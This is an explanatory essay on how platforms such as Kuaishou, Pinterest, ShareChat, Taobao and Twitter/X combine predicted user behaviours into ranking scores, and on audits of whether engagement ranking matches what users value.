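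Pantheon increased the number of users who clicked on a live stream by 0.5% to 1.7% in four parts of the app. It uses the prediction model's internal representations, which carry more detail than the predictions, but most of the offline gain came from replacing the formula with a network. The AUC for clicks was 0.612 with the formula, 0.632 with a network given only the predictions, and 0.638 with the richer inputs.

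The network's priorities were close to those of the formula it replaced. Cao and colleagues measured how strongly the final ranking followed each of six predictions and describe the order of importance as unchanged, though in their figures only the bottom two, likes and follows, swap places. The gain probably came less from new priorities than from applying the old ones more flexibly to each user and stream.

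Engineers lose some control in return. Kuaishou mixes live streams with short videos, and the team found that a higher average score from Pantheon makes the app show more live streams, while a wider spread makes them appear earlier. Retraining with different weights can therefore change how much live content people see, and the team has to rescale a new version's scores to compare two versions fairly. With a weighted sum, an engineer could calculate the change in the average score from the weights and the average predictions. Engineers also can't make a trained feed less quarrelsome by lowering a reply weight from 5 to 2. They would have to change the labels or the loss, retrain the model, and run a test to see what else had changed.

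Systems based on reinforcement learning also depend on human choices, because people have to define the reward. In *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), the reward is a weighted sum of watching, liking, sharing and commenting. The designers set the weights by studying how each behaviour relates to the time people later spend in the app. *SaFRO* (2026), which ranks videos in search results, trains a model to predict satisfaction from whether the user comes back and whether they rephrase the search. A rephrased search always scores zero. This is sensible when the first results were useless, but a search also scores zero when the user enjoyed the results and then searched for something more specific.

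### Adding viewers' answers

Learning from behaviour can promote videos that people dislike, and better training makes this risk worse. If people comment most on videos that annoy them, a network that treats comments as approval will find such videos more efficiently than a crude formula would. Kuaishou first responded by asking viewers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system that displays the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of some videos. Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

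The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it respond, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers. If engineers just added these answers to the training data, the much larger volume of behavioural data would outweigh them. EASQ takes three steps to prevent this.

1. It adds a small set of extra parameters to the ranking network, using a technique called LoRA that adapts a large model cheaply. Only the answers train these parameters, and the main score can use what they have learned.
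2. A separate branch of the network learns from the answers to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.
3. A further loss term adjusts the main score. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. Here the pairs are videos, and the loss falls as the main score separates the satisfying video from the other one more widely than the separate branch does.

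The app ranks videos by the main score alone. The full loss is

loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × answer loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

and the engineers have to choose λ₁ and λ₂. The best λ₁ differed between the two parts of the app that they studied, and too high a λ₂ made the ranking worse.

In a seven-day A/B test, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the app and 0.53% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Time in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%. These results are stronger evidence about satisfaction than EMER's, because the test recorded what viewers said as well as what they did. But the same questionnaire was used to train and evaluate the system, so the test can't reveal a fault in the questionnaire. One possible fault is that the question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses viewers who disliked a video enough to swipe away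 at once. The small share of viewers who answer may also differ from the rest.

Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire answers against behaviour. People who said they were satisfied watched and interacted more than usual, and those who said they were dissatisfied did so less than usual. This suggests that the answers are reliable for the average video, but it can't show that they are right when they contradict behaviour, which is what the questionnaire is meant to correct.

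### Survey models at other companies

Other platforms deal with scarce survey answers by training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube explained that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only videos with four or five stars towards "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for the viewers who gave none, and the company holds back some real answers to check it. YouTube said that its system follows no set formula and gives little weight to shares from someone who shares everything, including videos they rate poorly. YouTube also demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers may be very satisfied with them. Its current help page, *Recommendations*, still lists satisfaction surveys among the signals it uses. At TikTok, Deng and Xiong (2024) use surveys in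 the feed mainly to limit bad experiences, since negative feedback is rare and algorithms tend to neglect it.

Meta asks Facebook users how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts their answers from the main system's predictions of their behaviour. The model's output becomes one more term in the formula rather than replacing it. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rule of thumb identified as matching a user's interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks are still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%.

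How well a survey answer predicts whether users return depends heavily on the question. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Meta staff (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), compared three survey questions as predictors of whether a user would return the next day. Without any survey answer, the model was right 78% of the time. Asking whether the video was worth the user's time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference. Asking how likely they were to come back for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83%, as might be expected, since that question is about returning.

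The team then trained a simple model to predict the answer and used it to adjust the ranking. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew as the chance fell further below 0.38. People chose the size of the boost and penalty, and how often the model had to be right before either applied. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and the prevalence of reported content by 1.4%.

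Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. Several platforms told them that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention but others did not, depending on the question's wording and how the company defined retention. Choosing the question, much like choosing the anchor in Twitter's model, therefore determines what the system will treat as value before training starts.

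### Giving more weight to conflicting signals

Kuaishou's other response to biased labels needs no new answers. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, start from the fact that predicted behaviours often disagree about which of two videos is better. Pairs on which they all agree are easy to learn and dominate training, while the network learns too little from the disputed ones. Their method, UAME, gives each video a predicted score μ and a variance σ², which measures how uncertain that score is. The probability that video i should rank above video j is then

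P(i above j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If i leads by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.84. If both variances are 2, the same lead gives only 0.69. A further loss term trains the variance to be high when a video's position varies a lot from one behaviour to another, such as 10th on watch time and 400th on likes.

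UAME then weights each training pair by its combined variance. The most uncertain pair in a batch gets a weight of 2 and the least uncertain gets 0. In a seven-day test, adding UAME to EMER raised likes by 0.94% and long views by 1.6%, but time in the app by only 0.05% and seven-day lifetime by 0.009%. Adding it to EASQ raised likes by 1.3% and time in the app by 0.07%. It also brought EASQ's rankings closer to the questionnaire answers, with the share of cases with a satisfying video in first place rising from 48.5% to 53.1%.

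Shao and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty shows where behaviour misleads. Across 3 million samples, uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the ranking implied by behaviour and the one implied by questionnaire answers. Disagreement between behaviours is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which behaviour to believe. Suppose two behaviours favour video A and one favours video B. The loss on that pair alone is lowest when the model gives A a two-thirds chance of being better, whether the pair's weight is 0.1 or 2. The weight matters only because the network can't fit every pair perfectly and has to fit some better than others.

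The method also cannot detect an error that all the behaviours share. A video that people find hard to resist may get more clicks, watch time and comments than one they would have been happier to see. Because the signals agree, the uncertainty is low and UAME gives the pair little weight, but anything the network does learn from the pair favours the wrong video. Correcting this error requires evidence other than behaviour, such as questionnaire answers. The improvement from 48.5% to 53.1% came from a system that was already learning from a questionnaire.

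## Keeping the formula and letting an algorithm choose the weights

A company can automate the choice of weights and still keep the weighted sum. It chooses an outcome and has an algorithm look for the weights that improve it most. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, used to do only part of this automatically. Its model predicts nine behaviours, including liking, sharing, viewing and ending the session. Staff searched for the weights whose score correlated best with users coming back, then adjusted them over several rounds of A/B tests. An A/B test measures the result directly, but it can compare only a few sets of weights at a time, and nine weights have a vast number of possible combinations.

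Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, describe ShareChat's replacement. They treat a set of weights as an action and the target metric as the reward for it. For three weeks, the company gave 4.5 million users randomly varied weights and logged what they did. The team could then estimate how a new set of weights would have performed without deploying it:

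estimated reward = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₙrₙ) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

Here r is one user's reward, and k is large if that user's random weights were close to the new ones and almost zero if they were far away. It also corrects for how likely ShareChat was to draw those weights. The team has to decide how similar the weights must be to count as close. A strict definition leaves few users and a noisy estimate, while a loose one includes people whose feeds used quite different weights.

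### Why the method aims low

Choosing the weights with the highest estimate would be a mistake. Among thousands of candidates, some will look excellent only because the few users near them happened to be unusually active, and the top candidate is quite likely to be one of these. ShareChat's method therefore maximises a cautious figure:

lower bound = estimate − 1.96 × standard error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of weights has an estimated gain of 3% with a standard error of 2 points, and another has an estimated gain of 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points. Their lower bounds are −0.9% and +1.0%, so the method picks the second.

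The bound protects the company only if the standard error is realistic. The usual formula counts every user, even when a few users with large values of k provide nearly all the evidence. Jeunen and colleagues estimate how many equally informative users would provide the same amount of evidence, and increase the standard error when that number is small. In simulations, the best version of this correction needed as little as one-sixtieth as much data as the usual formula for its 95% intervals to contain the right answer 95% of the time.

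The team recommends drawing the random weights from a bell curve, which puts more of the draws near the current weights. If the company instead drew each of eight weights evenly from a range around its current value, only about 17% of draws would keep all eight within the middle 80% of their ranges (0.8⁸). Most users would get at least one weight far from the current one, and the company would learn little about small changes, which are the ones it is most likely to make.

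Retention was too noisy to use as the reward, since the intervals around its estimates included gains of up to 300%. The team replaced it with a learned metric, trained on past A/B tests to detect real differences as reliably as possible. The team then tested the algorithm's weights for two weeks on two short-video platforms. The table gives 95% intervals for the change relative to the hand-tuned weights.

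| | First platform, one set of weights | Second platform, a set for each feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 6.4 million | 10 million |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learned reward, which is partly a proxy for retention, rose on both platforms, but retention itself clearly rose only on the second. The gains are small, as we would expect from Dawes's "flat maximum" if years of tuning had already brought the old weights close to the best ones. On the first platform, the method produced nine numbers that apply to every user, so an employee can read, question or overrule them just as if a colleague had chosen them.

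### Pinterest's weights for each request

Pinterest lets the weights change from one request to the next. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind its home feed, where people browse images called Pins and save them to boards. They write that hand-set weights are simple and easy to debug, but that a change often takes weeks or months from idea to launch, and that managers have to choose between test results without seeing which other trade-offs were possible. Hand-set weights also become outdated because Pinterest frequently updates the model whose predictions they multiply, and every user gets the same weights, whatever they came to do.

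The new system sets two weights and leaves the rest unchanged. One multiplies the prediction for saves, and the other multiplies the prediction for related-Pin impressions, which occur when Pinterest shows someone a Pin because it is related to another. Together these two terms make up almost 90% of the ranking score. Pinterest had fixed the weights at 91.6 for saves and 9.1 for related Pins. The system instead picks the save weight from seven evenly spaced values between 10 and 200, and the related-Pin weight from seven between 1 and 30, which gives 49 possible pairs. The ranges are wide enough that raising the related-Pin weight from 1 to 30 takes that term from under 1% of the score to nearly half.

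Pinterest uses a random pair of weights for 1.25% of requests and records what follows to learn what each pair does. Because the pair is random, people who get a high save weight don't differ systematically from people who get a low one. A neural network trained on 14 days of these requests estimates two probabilities for any user and any pair. Q(save) is the chance that the request leads to at least one save, and Q(related) is the chance of at least one related-Pin impression. Two saves count the same as 200, which keeps a few very active people from dominating the training but discards information about how much anyone liked the feed.

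For each request, the system chooses the pair of weights with the highest value of

α × Q(related) + (1 − α) × Q(save)

where α (alpha) is a setting between 0 and 1 that people choose. The invented example below shows three of the 49 pairs for one user.

| Save weight, related-Pin weight | Q(save) | Q(related) | Result at α = 0.10 | Result at α = 0.24 | Result at α = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
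| 168, 6 | 0.080 | 0.300 | **0.102** | 0.133 | 0.190 |
| 105, 11 | 0.076 | 0.318 | 0.100 | **0.134** | 0.197 |
| 42, 25 | 0.060 | 0.345 | 0.089 | 0.128 | **0.203** |

As α rises, the system moves to pairs of weights that favour related Pins. A second user might almost never save anything, whatever the weights. Q(save) would then hardly vary between pairs, so Q(related) would determine the choice, and the same α could lead to a different pair.

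So α is also a weight, but it multiplies predictions about a whole request, whereas the old weights multiplied predictions about a single Pin. At α = 0.24, one percentage point on the chance of a save is worth about 3.2 points on the chance of a related-Pin impression (0.76 divided by 0.24). Someone at Pinterest still has to decide whether that ratio is right.

### Seeing the trade-offs before choosing one

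Changing α doesn't require retraining, so the team could compare 25 values of it on another seven days of randomised requests. For each value, they kept only the requests where the random pair matched the one the system would have chosen, about one in 49, and averaged the outcomes. These requests are a fair sample because the pairs were picked at random.

Next, the team discarded any setting if another was better on one outcome and at least as good on the other. The remaining settings form a Pareto frontier, along which related-Pin impressions rise only if saves fall, and vice versa. Managers can pick a point on the frontier, and an engineer can switch to it, or back to the old fixed weights, by changing the configuration.

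Pinterest ran a two-week A/B test of three settings, each on 1% of home feed traffic. A "successful session" is one with at least one key positive action.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, measured | Related-Pin impressions, predicted | Related-Pin impressions, measured | Successful sessions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
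| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The main result is the 0.13% rise in successful sessions, which came from the setting that raised saves the least. A manager who looked only at saves would have picked the setting that did worst on successful sessions, the broader measure.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the offline predictions closely matched the test, with correlations of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-Pin impressions. But each correlation is based on three points and measures the pattern across settings rather than the size of the effects. A second test used a different α for each of three groups of users. Among the least active users, the method predicted that two of the settings would raise saves by 3.12% and 0.70%. Saves fell by 1.42% and 2.44%, yet the correlation for that group was still 0.929. The frontier is a good guide to which setting favours saves,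 but it is less reliable for predicting whether a setting will beat the old weights on both outcomes.

The team also tested whether the system had merely found better fixed weights by giving everyone its average weights, such as 11.83 for related Pins instead of 9.1. Saves fell by 0.24% and successful sessions rose by only 0.02%. In the same comparison, the system with varying weights raised saves by 0.12% and successful sessions by 0.11%. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from fitting the weights to the request.

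The system accounts only for what happens immediately after a request. It doesn't estimate whether someone will return next month, and a single α can't balance three or more outcomes.

### Stand-ins for an outcome that comes later

When the outcome a company wants is slow or noisy, it needs a quicker proxy, such as ShareChat's learned reward. In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to build one for search on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Their target is the amount a shopper spends over four days. They call this "long-term user value", though four days is not very long and spending does not measure value to the shopper.

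The difficulty is that spending belongs to a shopper, while a ranking has to score individual products. Giving every product the shopper saw the same label would reveal nothing about which ones helped. Training gets round this in four steps:

1. A network looks at the shopper and the search, and assigns weights to 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of an expensive purchase. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The weighted sum is the product's proxy score.
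2. The system averages the proxy score over everything the shopper saw that day, and adjusts the average to what it would have been over 100 products.
3. A second network learns to predict four-day spending from this average, P, and from what Taobao knows about the shopper.
4. The second network estimates how much spending would rise if P were 5% higher, and the first network adjusts its weights to make that rise as large as possible.

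The quantity in the last step, with spending averaged over all shoppers, is

relative effect = (spending at 1.05P − spending at P) / spending at P

Taobao intends to raise the proxy by adding it as a new term to its ranking formula, while the older terms keep their weights. It therefore needs a proxy that increases spending when raised. A proxy that merely correlates with high spending would be easier to find, but a score that is high for people who already spend a lot can predict spending very well even if raising it would not make anyone spend more.

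Training for the effect gave a value of 0.053, meaning 5.3% more spending for a 5% rise in the proxy, compared with 0.022 when the team trained for high predicted spending. The causal part of the training explains only part of that difference, since it reached 0.031 on its own. A supplementary term reached 0.048 without the causal part. This term rewards a proxy for ranking shoppers in the same order as their spending, after adjusting for the type of shopper.

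All these values are also estimates from the second network, which learned from ordinary logs in which nobody had randomised the weights. A shopper who has already decided to buy may search more precisely, see products with higher predicted purchases, and spend more, without the ranking causing any of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest randomly varying how strongly the proxy counts. In a 41-day A/B test, their proxy raised sales and clicks by 0.36% each and purchases by 0.12%, compared with Taobao's conventional proxy. The test is good evidence that the proxy is useful to Taobao, but it doesn't confirm the 5.3%.

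Past A/B tests offer firmer causal evidence because they were randomised. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) combines several short-term metrics into one proxy, using records of how earlier tests changed both those metrics and the long-term outcome. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) balance how well a proxy predicts the long-term effect against how clearly it responds in a short test. Using experiments from a large recommender system, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the company's main metric and consistently moved in the same direction. A company can use these methods only if it has run many experiments and waited for the long-term results.

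### The target is still a choice

The Taobao weights depend heavily on which outcome people set as the system's target. The table shows the average weight on two of the 17 predictions for three targets.

| Target over four days | Click | Purchase above 1,000, after a click |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0.000 |
| Amount spent | 0.404 | 0.205 |

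An earlier Pinterest system shows how letting an algorithm choose the weights affects users. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of weights for ranking ads, which a leadership team from several departments had previously set. They ran A/B tests with different rewards for the algorithm.

| Reward the system maximised | Revenue | Click rate | Conversion rate |
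|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user actions, weighted by type of ad campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +1.26% |
| Revenue alone | +0.23% | −0.74% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks, weighted the same for most or all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | −1.05% |

The first reward had its own hand-set weights. For campaigns that seek clicks, for instance, it gave a weight of 1.0 to the predicted chance of a click and 0.5 to the predicted chance of a click lasting over 30 seconds.

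At Kuaishou, people put their opinions about the ranking weights back into the system through the reward. In *GRADE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to set four weights for each search in the app's marketplace. When the reward was a simple performance measure, the network learned to score well on the training data in ways that didn't carry over, which is known as reward hacking. The team's fix included a rule about what good weights look like. The network gets a bonus if the weight on orders exceeds a chosen percentage of the largest other weight by up to 0.4, and a penalty if the weight on orders falls outside that range. A similar rule covers the weight on conversions.

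The team also rewarded rankings that agreed with the prediction model, because purchases are too rare for the network to learn much from them. With both additions, orders per thousand impressions rose by 1.78% in an A/B test, compared with 0.93% for a reward based on user feedback alone. Sales value per thousand impressions rose by 0.52% with both additions but fell by 0.46% with the feedback-only reward. The team tested both additions together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the designers' rule.

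### Explaining a weight that an algorithm chose

If a Pinterest user complains that the feed is full of related Pins, an employee with the request's log could see that the system used, for example, a save weight of 42 and a related-Pin weight of 25, and recompute every Pin's score. That is more than most neural combining models allow. But the system used those weights because another network expected them to work best, given the user's profile and history. When Pinterest trained versions of that network on one kind of information at a time, information about the user helped most, and context such as the device and time of day helped much less. The weights therefore depend mostly on what the network has learned about the user, which the formula doesn't show.

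Average weights give some idea of what such a network is doing. Yang and colleagues grouped users by how often they had clicked on ads. For frequent clickers, the system raised the weight on clicks and lowered both the weight on conversions and the minimum revenue an ad had to bring in. The pattern is sensible, but it doesn't explain the weights in any single request. The grid keeps the weight on saves between 0 and 200 whatever the network learns, and Pinterest uses the old fixed weights if the network doesn't return new ones in time.

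*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used a language model to choose weights for Discover, its feed of recommended content. One agent, running on Google's Gemini model, reads the results of earlier experiments and proposes new weights with an explanation for each change. A second agent criticises the proposals and drops the weaker ones, and a person reviews the rest before an A/B test starts. Using the system to tune the weights that combine predictions in the main ranking stage raised two unnamed engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%. The explanations are hypotheses, and a successful test shows that the weights work without confirming the explanation. Still, unlike the Pinterest network, this system gives the reviewer explanations to challenge before any user sees the result.

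The weight shown in a recommender's settings may not be the one in use. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that helps staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent run several recommenders. In one of these recommenders, the system found an item whose effective weight was 67 times lower than the value shown to operators. It caught the error by dividing the item's final score by its predicted click rate, which is possible only when the formula is simple enough to work backwards. That weight applied to an item rather than a behaviour, but in either case the settings can differ from what is used in live rankings.

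## Whether inferred value matches what users want

Working backwards through a formula can show which weight is really in use, but not whether a ranking score tracks what users value. Psychologists have the same problem measuring depression and reading ability, which they can't observe directly either. They ask whether a test is valid, meaning whether the evidence supports the claim that it measures what its designers say it does. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds of evidence for validity from the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the leading handbook on the subject, and apply them to recommenders.

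### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure includes the right components. For example, a measure of socio-economic status that counts income but ignores wealth leaves out part of the concept. A platform that logs only clicks has the same problem, and neither better weights nor a better model can solve it. Milli, Belli and Hardt conclude that platforms have to give users richer ways to respond.

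Evidence based on cognitive processes concerns whether people act for the reasons designers assume. If students do well on a reading test by always picking the longest answer, the test doesn't measure reading. Researchers can discover this by asking students to think aloud. For a feed, they could ask people why they replied to a post.

Evidence based on internal structure comes from checking whether the parts of a measure relate to one another as expected. For example, if the questions in a test get harder, fewer students should answer the later ones correctly.

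Evidence based on relations with other variables shows how a measure relates to things outside it. For example, a new depression scale should agree with older depression scales more than with scales for other disorders. Inferred value should predict which posts users say they value, and should not depend on the sex or race of whoever wrote the post.

Evidence based on consequences comes from what happens when a measure is used. If a school uses a maths test to sort pupils into classes and they learn no more than before, the school has a reason to doubt the test. If more users complain or leave after a platform starts ranking by inferred value, the platform has a similar reason to doubt that measure.

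| Evidence | Hand-set weights at Facebook | Anchor model at Twitter | Trained combining models at Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Likes, reactions, comments, reshares and others | 14 behaviours and "See less often" | Eight predicted behaviours; EASQ adds questionnaire answers |
| Cognitive processes | Survey of 69,000 people on which feedback they find meaningful | None reported | None reported |
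| Internal structure | Nothing to test | Expected relations held once the researchers had revised the network | Predictions often conflict |
| Relations with other variables | Many users said their feeds had got worse | None reported | Some agreement with questionnaire answers |
| Consequences | Less misinformation after the angry weight fell to zero | No online test | A/B tests of behaviour and questionnaire answers |

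Facebook has the fullest column partly because its formula ran for years and its internal papers leaked. Much of that evidence was unfavourable.

Hand-set weights have no internal structure to test against the logs. A weight of 5 on replies, for example, implies nothing about how often people who reply also press "See less often". The anchor model does imply such relationships between behaviors, and its designers rejected one version because of them. This testability is an advantage of value inference, but a limited one, because a model that measured how strongly people react, instead of how much they value an item, would also rank a retweet above a click.

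The designers of Kuaishou's trained models disagree about how well predicted behaviours reflect user satisfaction. He and colleagues assume that each predicted behaviour reflects a different facet of satisfaction, so a ranking that improves on all of them must raise overall satisfaction. Shao and colleagues reply that the predictions often contradict one another and depart from what people prefer.

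Li and colleagues present the agreement between questionnaire answers and behaviour as convergent validity, a standard from psychology that requires related measures to correlate strongly but remain conceptually distinct. They do not test whether the two measures are distinct, which matters more here because a questionnaire that always agreed with behaviour would add no information.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

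Outside researchers have produced the best evidence on how engagement ranking relates to stated preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's choices from the user's choice of whom to follow.

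Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether it was political, which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
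| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time, and the reader would prefer it about 45% of the time. The effect is therefore large for anger and fairly small for preference. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit's evidence that engagement ranking fails is limited to politics. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 standard deviations each). Readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

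The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline. Many tweets had tied scores. When the researchers added a rule that users had not asked for, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase.

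The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets available for re-ranking. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other political side. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets' emotions and hostility separately, and its labels gave similar results.

### What X users value and what X amplified

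Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared feeds with people's broader values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and recorded how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would reach the For You feed, and correlated these estimates with each person's ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the feed and the person ranked the values in the same order, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

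Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.302), but the values the algorithm amplified were slightly opposed to their own (−0.150, 95% interval −0.169 to −0.132). Results differed by party and type of engagement.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
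| Values in posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest replies explain the mismatch. People, and Democrats in particular, reply to posts that offend their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so their replies lead it to show them more such posts, which draw more replies.

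The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the data on individuals contain 961 actions by 149 people. If the same share applies there, the figures for replies rest on about 65 actions. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. Their measure is also indirect. They compared the themes of posts with people's priorities in life and did not ask whether anyone was glad to have seen a particular post. The two may differ, since someone who cares more about kindness than about security may still want to see a flood warning.

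404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, who supported part of the explanation by calling the reply prediction the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". Bier said the company had recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The change would rank strangers' posts lower relative to friends' posts, so an angry reply to a stranger would count for less.

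### Engagement against stated preference, weights against inference

Bier's fix was a multiplier set by hand. The audits are evidence against ranking political posts by engagement, but they provide little evidence about whether people or a model should decide how much each behaviour counts. Kuaishou's models learn how to combine predictions and still optimise mostly for engagement, so the same criticism applies to them. Conversely, a formula with hand-set weights can include predicted survey answers, as Meta's does.

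Neither audit tested a model that infers value. The re-ranked Twitter timeline used each person's answers about each tweet, which a platform almost never has. A model that infers value would have to estimate those answers from likes, replies and clicks, and the audit did not measure how accurate the estimates would be.

The results for replies give some reason to doubt that inferred value matches what users want. Twitter's anchor model treated a reply as nearly as good a sign of value as a like (0.93 against 0.95), but in the X audit people replied to posts that were much further from their values than the posts they liked. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the anchor model covered notifications, which are often about accounts the user follows, and its definition of value is narrower than a person's priorities in life. But if replies to notifications are often angry too, the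 anchor model didn't account for this, and a survey of people who had just replied could have revealed the error.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Meta, whose survey-trained model identified videos that matched users' interests more accurately than the company's earlier rule of thumb did. This is good evidence that a trained model can predict survey answers better than a simple rule can, but it doesn't apply to the anchor method, which uses no survey answers.

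### Why time in the app cannot settle it

Companies often report longer visits as evidence of satisfaction. Li and colleagues take EASQ's gains in time spent as a sign of "sustained user value", and Shao and colleagues list time in the app among their "user satisfaction metrics". But people also stay longer when they are tempted to, so the gain alone can't show that they were more satisfied. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one, but the later audit found that users liked the ranked timeline's political tweets less.

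In an experiment with news articles, engagement and reflective value moved in opposite directions. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 articles. Participants also indicated which articles they were inclined to read now or save for later. The researchers trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from that person's responses to the other 42.

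They then recruited 6,488 new people, collected their responses to the 42 articles, and recommended one of the remaining ten. One group got the article that one model predicted they would actually most want to read, another got the article that a second model predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a third got a random article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' top articles differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, before giving the ratings below on a seven-point scale.

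| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay 19% more for the service that followed their ideals. A company that judged the two systems by clicks would have kept the other one, even though users said it left them worse off.

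This is also the most encouraging result for value inference, because the model learned to predict from simple responses what people wanted on reflection, and acting on its predictions made them feel better off. But both systems learned their mappings in the same way from the same responses and differed only in what they learned to predict. The experiment therefore compares two references for value and does not test hand-set weights.

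A dull feed also shortens visits, so a fall in time spent doesn't prove quality either. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment that re-ranked people's X feeds to show more or fewer hostile political posts. Those who saw fewer spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, while greater exposure was associated with more anger and sadness. Judging whether the less hostile feed was better requires deciding how much those emotions matter.

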